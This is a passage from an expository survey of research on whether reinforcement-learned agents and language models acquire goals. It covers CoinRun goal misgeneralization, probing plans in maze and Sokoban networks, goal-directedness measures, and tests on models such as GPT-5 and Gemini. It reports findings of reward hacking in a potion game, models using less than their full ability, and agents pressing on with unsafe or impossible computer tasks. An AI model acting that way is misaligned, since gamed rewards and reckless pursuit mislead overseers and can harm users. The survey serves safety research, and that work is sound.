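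Marks and colleagues accept that much more reinforcement learning could create goals outside the character. Networks that learn chess or Go from scratch show that reward can produce goal-directed behavior with no human character to build on. But adapting an existing character may be easier than building something new, as long as the tasks suit a humanlike assistant. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that the persona account became a worse guide to assistants' behavior.

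## Experiments on small reinforcement-learned agents

Researchers can test which goals reward produces by training small agents on simple games. They know every reward an agent received, and they can examine its network afterward for a goal or a plan. Most of these agents learn without any human examples, so if they acquire a goal, they did not copy it from human-written text.

### The coin at the end of the level

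*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

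The share of coins collected understates this failure, because an agent running through a level often touches the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin, and when it passed the coin, it kept moving to the right.

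A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin far more reliably when 2 percent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure, then varied the coin's position within the last 20 percent of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. These results fit the calculation for the mazes with red doors, where a 2 percent disagreement between two goals slows correction but doesn't prevent it.

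The amount of variety needed differs from game to game. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese after training, the agent still went to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

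*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their largest expected regret instead of maximizing average reward. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. Maximizing average reward gives rare levels little weight. But an agent that misses a misplaced coin loses the full reward on that level, so minimizing the largest regret gives such levels great weight, however rare they are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the policy that minimizes the largest regret. Like standard training, they can't ensure that an agent learns the intended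 goal if another goal rewards the same behavior on every available level.

### A wrong goal or no goal

The CoinRun agent may have had the goal of reaching the end of the level, or it may have had no goal and followed a rule such as "go right, and jump when something is in the way". Both explanations predict that it would run past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues tested one version of the first explanation by making the end wall permeable. An agent with the goal of being at the wall should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. This is evidence that it had learned to move right rather than to get to the wall. Moving right fits the definition of a goal poorly, because no state of affairs would complete it. A more decisive test would be a level in which the only route to the end first leads left. An agent with the goal of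 reaching the end would take that route, while one with a rule for moving right would get stuck.

The training method also used a critic, a component that estimates future reward and helps train the policy. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so a researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behavior at the permeable wall.

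The maze agent is a better candidate for a wrong goal, because a rule for moving up and right would lead it into dead ends. To reach the corner, it has to choose paths by where they go. Another experiment produced something like an instrumental goal that had become final. Opening a chest earned the agent a reward and used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

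Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for distinguishing a wrong goal from no goal. Given an observed path, the test compares the hypothesis that an agent was heading for some square with the hypothesis that a device was following a fixed rule for how to move in each situation. It averages the probability of the path over many possible target squares and over many possible rules, then compares the two averages. On a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.07 for paths that wandered until they happened on a memorized route. The researchers had scripted these paths, so the result shows that the test can separate clear cases, but it does not show whether the CoinRun agent has a wrong goal or none. They also note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

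### Preferences that survive further training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 trained on one object and then on a second, which in a few cases was the same as the first. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colors and shapes that no agent had trained on, and recorded which object it reached first. They repeated this test 100 times for each of 276 pairs of objects.

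To measure coherence, they gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If object A scores 1 point more than object B, and B scores 1 point more than object C, the agent should choose A over B 73 percent of the time and A over C 88 percent of the time. The 24 scores, one for each object, therefore have to account for all 276 pairs. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each of the rest. The predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time, although nothing in training had rewarded consistency between objects.

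The consistent scores are evidence that agents don't simply behave erratically outside their training. They are weaker evidence that agents have goals, because an agent could produce them just by being drawn more strongly to some shapes and colors than to others.

Agents trained on one object and then another were still attracted to the first object's features, even those the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have. An agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring could therefore end up with different preferences from one trained in the opposite order.

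Predicting which feature an agent will pursue is harder. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than color. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. The reward favored neither feature in these experiments, so the choice must have depended on details of the network and the images.

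Brown and Young tried to predict such outcomes from an agent's training history. They simulated a few variables representing how much the agent valued certain features, rather than the whole network, and adjusted those variables in whatever direction would have earned more reward. The method predicted the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training that the researchers had not used to fit it. If something similar works for larger systems, developers might be able to forecast an unintended goal before training.

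### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for goals inside one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. After training, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

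Mini and colleagues first checked whether this choice was random. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, they used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Their predictions were 82.4 percent accurate, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. Of two pieces of cheese the same number of steps away, the agent was more likely to go for the one that was closer in a straight line. They concluded that the agent had at least two goals and that the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

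The researchers then looked at the network's activity. This kind of network processes an image through grids of numbers called channels, each roughly like a map of the maze. About halfway through, the network had 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers. They inspected these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was.

To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the values in all 11 with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behavior mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

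Next, the researchers edited the channels directly. Setting a single number in a channel to 5.5 was often enough to make the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the matching part of the maze. They measured control by the typical probability of each move along the path to the chosen square. This probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. The researchers could not steer the agent to some parts of the maze.

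The edits may have changed what the agent perceived rather than the contents of Carlsmith's "goal slot". An agent that seeks cheese will go to the wrong place if its network represents the cheese as being there, even though its goal is unchanged. Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers measured the difference in the network's activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting that difference made the agent much less likely to seek the cheese, often as if it could not see it, but adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more. The study still shows that reward can produce an internal representation of a target that guides behavior. That representation was redundant, spread over many channels, and competed with a separate pull toward the corner, which is closer to the messy picture of goals than to the clean one.

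### Plans in Sokoban networks

Having a goal is different from planning how to reach it. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 researchers trained a network called DRC to play it. DRC has a memory laid out like the board and updates it several times before each move. Its designers did not program a planner or a model of how boxes move. But it solved more levels when it had to wait before its first move, which suggested that it was using the time to plan.

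In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the agent's plan inside its network. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would step onto each square. The probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square, and they did far better than probes that received the board instead. When drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate while the agent waited.

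The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. To make it take the long one, the researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with patterns from random probes.

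| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore used the information that the probes found. To see when the plans appeared, Bush and colleagues examined checkpoints from every million steps of the first 50 million, out of 250 million training steps. The probes became accurate around when the agent began to benefit from waiting.

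*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team, reports similar plans on harder levels. The team's probe correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the plan changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. Edits often failed when they would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, so the team also measured how often the network could be made to take at least one of the three alternative directions, and found that it could in 82.5 percent of cases. Most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After that, the benefit grew slightly on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones, possibly because the network had learned when to take time without being forced to.

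The agent sometimes walked in a circle and came back without touching a box, though each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Its plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at matched moments outside them. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared. The circles are a small example of instrumental behavior that nobody programmed, in which the agent gives up some reward for time to plan.

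The team's next paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the network makes its plans. The researchers found 59 channels that recorded future paths, so they could read the plan without a probe. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent.

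1. The network marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. It extends these into chains of moves, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along a chain and erase it.
4. If two chains suggest different moves at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

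It is less clear whether this counts as search toward a learned objective. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network did not search in the full sense, because they found no sign that it compared the value of complete plans. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues argued that it was a real example of the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues had described. They also found a harmless difference between what the network had learned and what training rewarded. Training penalized every step, but the path channels did not record a path's length. The network tended to choose short paths only because those usually connected to the target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

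The 2025 interpretation is reasonable, since the network develops competing partial plans and keeps those that lead from a box to a target. This is strong evidence that reward alone can produce planning toward a target. The mechanism also appeared in four other networks the team trained independently. DRC's design probably helped, because its memory is shaped like the board and updates repeatedly, which suits this kind of planning. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a second game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

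The Sokoban plans are also limited to the game. The network trained on one task and can only output moves in four directions, so it couldn't act on a goal outside the puzzle even if it had one. Each plan is useless once the level ends. Brown and Young's agents come closer to showing persistence because their preferences outlasted a change in the reward, but they too stayed in the same kind of maze. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would carry a goal from one kind of task to another.

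### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied a larger network with a design closer to that of a language model. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines this network with a hand-written search through possible moves. The researchers removed the search, so the network had to choose a move after processing the position once. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were likely to require looking ahead.

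Their probe predicted the player's best move two turns ahead, after the opponent's reply, with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a network with random weights. To test whether this information affected the network's choice of move, the researchers replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. When they did this at the square where the later move would land, a correct first move with a probability of 50 percent would typically fall to about 13 percent. At even the most sensitive of the unrelated squares, it would fall only to about 37 percent.

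This network was trained by supervised learning, rather than from reward alone, on games that an earlier version had played using the hand-written search. It may therefore have learned to look ahead by imitating the search's results. By Butlin's standard it would have no goals, although it seems to plan. Jenner and colleagues analyzed a finished network, so their results don't show when in training the ability appeared. They also did not test whether the network compared different lines of play.

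Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this varied greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that look-ahead can work normally in some puzzles and still be overridden by learned priors, which are general expectations about good moves. Finding a plan inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what it will do, because the network may not follow the plan.

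### A general detector of goal-directedness

In the maze and Sokoban studies, researchers already had a good idea of what the agent might be pursuing. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to build a detector that would work without such a guess. They had to deal with the fact that some reward function fits any behavior. Their answer was to ask how many reward functions a policy is good for, and to compare two ways of picking a policy. One is to choose a policy at random. The other is to choose a reward function at random and then find the best policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness, G, is

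G = P(policy | random reward function) / P(policy | random choice)

In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, policies that always take the same action in the same state. A random choice picks any particular one about once in a million tries. If a policy is best for 1 in 10,000 random reward functions, its G is about 105.

Checking every reward function is impractical, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a policy came from a reward function. If that probability is 0.8, the estimate of G is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. In other versions of the measure, they used sparse reward functions, which attach a reward to only a few states or moves, as a stand-in for simple goals.

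The method had some success in small artificial worlds. Policies that came from reward functions were less likely to stay in one state forever and tended to pass through states with more options, and the classifier could use these signs. It was not good at telling policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary random rewards. The results were inconclusive in a larger game in which a taxi has to deliver a passenger.

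The classifier failed one check in the taxi game. Xu and Rivera took trained policies and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the policies' goal-directedness scores, but the classifier rated them about the same as the originals. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifier was not measuring coherence over long periods.

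The researchers also applied the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on feedback about every piece of text in an answer and others on feedback about only one or ten pieces, then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their internal activity. The classifier still worked when the copies had trained on a different set of math problems. However, it detected how much feedback the copies had received, so its success does not show that any of them pursued a goal.

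## Tests that separate goal-directedness from ability in language models

A language model that builds a poor tower out of blocks may be bad at measuring them, or it may be able to measure them but not do so. Its score is the same either way, so a success rate alone can't show whether a system has a goal or how hard it pursues one.

One way to separate goal-directedness from ability is to make a test so easy that a lack of skill can't explain failure. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* to measure tendencies such as risk aversion. In one of their examples, a system that may be biased toward red things has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The researchers used prompts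 to push six families of models toward or away from each tendency, and their estimates of the tendencies predicted the models' behavior on new tasks. Those estimates and measures of capability together predicted it better than either did alone.

Easy questions are less useful for studying goal-directedness, because persistence matters most on long, difficult tasks. Those tasks also require skill, so researchers have looked for ways to measure goal-directedness on tasks that a system can fail.

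### How well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure based on Dennett's test of whether assuming a goal helps predict behavior. MEG measures how much better an observer predicts a system's actions by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random.

The observer first needs a model of an agent that pursues the goal with some degree of competence. For a single decision, the model gives action *a* in situation *s* the probability

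π_β(a | s) = e^(β · u(s, a)) / Σ e^(β · u(s, b))

Here u(s, a) is the expected utility of the action, and the sum runs over every available action *b*. At β = 0 the modeled agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. Among all policies that achieve the same average utility, this one is the most random, or has the highest entropy, so it assumes as little as possible about the agent. The measure is then

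MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k) ]

where *k* is the number of available actions, the sum covers all the agent's decisions, and the average is over what the agent actually does. The first logarithm is the score of a prediction based on the goal, and the second is the score of a random guess.

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which has cheese, and goes to the cheese 90 percent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1.

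1. A random guess gives each direction a probability of 0.5, which scores ln 0.5, or −0.693.
2. The best value of β is about 1.10, at which the modeled agent also goes to the cheese 90 percent of the time.
3. That prediction scores 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.325.
4. The difference is 0.368, so the mouse's goal-directedness is about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, one that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always finds it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that goes the wrong way 90 percent of the time scores 0.37, the same as one that goes the right way 90 percent of the time, because the cheese's location predicts their behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark cases where the mouse mostly goes the wrong way.

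The score depends on what the observer knows. Suppose a mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but its sense of smell is right only 80 percent of the time. An observer who knows only where the cheese is will give the mouse a score of 0.19, although it is doing its best. One who also knows what the mouse smelled will give it 0.69. To separate goal-directedness from ability in this way, researchers have to know what the system believes about its surroundings, which is hard to find out for a language model.

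MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in a small grid world. When they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, an optimal agent's score for that goal fell, because more behaviors now succeeded by chance. They also warn against applying the measure to a language model's own text. As with the twitching creature, some utility function would fit whatever the model wrote.

### Comparing performance with ability

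Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured a model's abilities separately and asked how much of them it used. They defined goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model used all of its relevant ability, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. A model with little ability can therefore still score 1.

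In the first of their four tasks, a model had three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters tall, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent. The researchers estimated what the model could achieve as follows.

1. They gave the model a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block, and they recorded its errors.
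2. They simulated the tower task by adding errors of this size to the real heights of the blocks.
3. In each simulation, they stacked the two blocks that now appeared tallest. The average height of these towers was the performance they expected from full use of the model's ability.
4. They compared this with the towers that the model had actually built.

If random towers averaged 15 centimeters, the simulated ones 17 and the model's own 16.5, its goal-directedness would be 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

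The second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and state the arrangement. In the third, the model also had to build the towers while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or showed it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In the fourth, the model also had to measure the blocks first. Everitt and colleagues ran these tasks on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

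Most of the models did not use their full ability. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor tower without doing so. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models managed the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation did not explain most of the shortfall.

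The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Ranking them by how many measurements they took in the height task, or by how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, gave a similar order. This suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about a model, at least on block tasks.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that capability and goal-directedness were not strongly related. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement on its own, but did no better than the other models when building was part of the larger task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The two highest scorers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were among the newest models tested, but eight models are too few to establish a trend or rule one out. The study also left out models that reason at length before answering, which have since become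 standard, because they often invented the environment's replies.

The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is also careless on the small tasks, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A low score can also result from a competing aim. For example, if developers trained a model to keep its answers short, it may stop measuring for that reason. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursue the goal in the prompt, not whether they have other goals.

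### What makes a model try harder

Varying the prompt given to the same model also helps separate effort from ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what its measuring ability allowed.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model would try harder for an outcome it prefers. They first inferred seven models' preferences from many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people in one country or another. Then they told each model that its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation was an entry in a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models compared the entries without knowing what was at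 stake.

Entries written for an outcome the model preferred beat those written for an outcome it ranked low 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. But entries written after a direct appeal to do well beat those written without one 76.8 percent of the time, and the improvement was statistically clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models were therefore able to produce better work that the judges could recognize.

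The sponsor's cause did affect the models' entries when it was harmful. Those entries won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries whose prompts named no sponsor or cause. The models may have been trained to avoid helping with such causes. A model may also treat a promise in a prompt as fictional, so the result doesn't prove that its preferences never affect its behavior. But it does suggest that a model's effort depends more on what it is told to do than on the outcomes it says it prefers.

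### Beliefs and plans in a grid world

An agent may pursue a goal but fail to reach it because it misperceives its surroundings. To address this problem, Arghal and colleagues tried to read an agent's beliefs from its internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to reach a goal square in as few moves as possible. The grids started at 7 by 7 cells and ranged from open spaces to mazes. The researchers made 10 grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the agent 10 times on each.

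The agent made more mistakes on harder grids. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent in open grids to 66.6 percent in the densest mazes. As with the block towers, these figures alone don't show whether the agent was pursuing the goal less consistently or just losing track of where things were.

When one of two equally short routes to the goal had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent, compared with 75.5 percent on the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

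To find out how the agent represented its surroundings, the researchers trained probes to identify the contents of each cell from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The resulting maps were about 75 percent accurate overall, and on average they placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their real positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on these maps and compared them with the moves the agent made.

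On average, 82.5 percent of the agent's moves were optimal on the map read from its activity. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on that map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many mistakes came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

That interpretation is plausible, but it probably explains fewer mistakes than the figure indicates. Some wrong moves will match a slightly inaccurate map by chance, and the maps also contain the probes' own errors. Depending on grid size, 61 to 87 percent of the moves that looked wrong on the probes' map were right on the real one, and overall the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the probes' map did.

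The model's activity changed as it reasoned. The accuracy of the maps fell from 75 percent before reasoning to 60 percent afterward, while the model's next move became easier to read. Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 percent afterward, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. The model seems to form a rough plan and then concentrate on its next step.

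Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary test of whether this information guides the model's moves. They replaced some of the model's activity with its activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing the activity in every layer did change it, but this overwrites so much that it doesn't reveal where the model stores its target. In the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied, changing one number was often enough to send the agent to a different place. The evidence that a stored target guides behavior is therefore much weaker for this language model than for the maze agent.

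### Goals that models choose for themselves

In all these tests, someone gave the model its goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) lets models choose their own goals in a game. The player picks one of six potions to brew, then guesses its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. The player learns only whether the recipe worked. After 144 free choices, the player takes a surprise test on all six potions.

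The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models, including Centaur, which its developers trained on data from psychology experiments. They used entropy to measure how varied each player's goals were. Entropy is 0 if the player always chooses the same potion and 1.79 if the player chooses all six equally often.

| | Chose the same potion as last time | Variety of goals | Correct recipes during play | Correct recipes on the test |
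|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 54% | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 35% | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |

People tended to learn one recipe after another and then practice them all, though nobody had told them about the test or paid them to learn. GPT-5 usually found the recipe for one easy potion and kept brewing it. Molinaro and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, but it is also a sensible choice for a player who only wants to brew a potion successfully each turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the first potion on the list and rarely found its recipe. Low ability doesn't fully explain this, because the model's success rate rose from 7 to 45 percent when the researchers presented the same task as learning acrobatic moves.

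GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both leading models at the time, yet they chose very different goals. When asked to reason step by step, both found more correct recipes, but their choices of goal differed even more. GPT-5 chose the same potion 98 percent of the time, and Gemini only 30 percent. Better performance therefore did not lead the models to choose goals in the same way. The goals came from a short menu and lasted for one game, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model has lasting goals of its own.

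### The objection that goals can't be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the formal model researchers chose for it. They support this with four variations on the mouse-and-cheese example.

- There is no cheese, so looking for cheese is no different from wandering at random.
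- A stone takes the mouse's place. It can't move, so its "best" behavior is the same as any other.
- A black hole takes the place of the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.
- Two mice compete for the cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from it, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure is 0 whenever a system can't affect the goal, which applies to the first two cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, so every mouse there is as goal-directed as it could be. The formula also gives 0 in the black hole case if every move has the same utility.

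The first three cases show that some situations provide no evidence about a goal. A hearing test in a silent room can't show who is deaf, but that doesn't make deafness a matter of opinion. The remedy is to test the mouse in a grid where its choices matter. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as a measure of evidence, so a low score need not mean that there is no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory deal with cases like the stone and the black hole, because it compares a system with what it is able to do. In both cases, the denominator of Everitt and colleagues' fraction is 0, so the score is undefined, which is reasonable when the test can't distinguish one kind of mouse from another.

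The two mice are a harder problem because, to interpret one mouse's move, an observer needs to know what it expects the other to do, which may depend on what the other expects of it. The calculations quickly become impractical, but a quantity can be objective even when it is too hard to calculate. The difficulty matters for language models because they deal with people and other AI systems, whereas the agents in these studies acted alone.

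Their objection about describing goals precisely is stronger. The combined method of Arghal and colleagues can rule out some descriptions, as when the test with the useless key showed that the agent's behavior did not depend only on reaching the goal square. But in these grids, "reach the goal square" and "do what the prompt says" lead to the same moves, and the probes could detect only what the researchers had trained them to detect. Changing the instruction could separate those two goals, but other possible goals would remain. Measurements of goal-directedness therefore depend on which possible goals researchers have listed.

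Looking inside the model gives researchers some evidence of what an agent believed when it made a mistake, which behavior alone does not. Researchers can also train new probes for each system instead of finding a signature common to all of them, which partly answers the objection that different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means. But internal evidence can't settle what the agent is pursuing until researchers can change a stored target and predict how the behavior will change.

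Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without first defining the agents' goals. This could reveal dangerous behavior that nobody had thought to test for. But to call an agent persistent, an observer still has to specify what it keeps trying to do. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. For safety, it may be enough to show that an agent reliably works around attempts to stop it, even if its goal could be described in several ways.

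### Whether more capable models are more goal-directed

Researchers have not shown that goal-directedness rises with capability once they measure the two separately. The best direct evidence is Everitt and colleagues' comparison of eight models, which found no strong relationship between the two. Arghal and colleagues studied only one model, so they couldn't test for a relationship.

Tests of agents that operate a computer also suggest that an agent can pursue a task without being able to complete it. *Just Do It!?* (2025) studied "blind goal-directedness", in which an agent pursues its task even though the task is unsafe, impossible or unreliable. The researchers scored an agent's intention to do this separately from whether it succeeded. Intention scores averaged 80.8 percent across all the models. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, scored 84.4 and 88.8 percent, but completed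 the undesired task only 21.1 and 17.7 percent of the time. Completion rates alone would have made these models look unusually safe. The test measures recklessness more than the use of ability, but it gives no sign that weak models are less intent on their tasks.

Goal-directedness and capability may still be related. Developers increasingly train models on long tasks, which should reward persistence, and the models in Everitt's study are now old. A better test would compare many models of different sizes and generations, including ones that reason at length, on tasks that are not trivial for any of them. But capability matters even if goal-directedness stays the same. If two models each use 80 percent of their ability toward a goal, the more capable one will still be better at achieving it.

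## How coherence changes as language models grow

If capability pushes a system toward coherence, larger language models should be more consistent than smaller ones. Two studies seem to disagree on whether they are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that larger models' choices were more consistent with one another, and concluded that language models develop value systems as they grow. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that larger models' mistakes are not reliably more consistent, and are sometimes less so. They expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

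### Choosing between pairs of outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B", a format known as forced choice because the respondent can't call the options equal or decline to answer.

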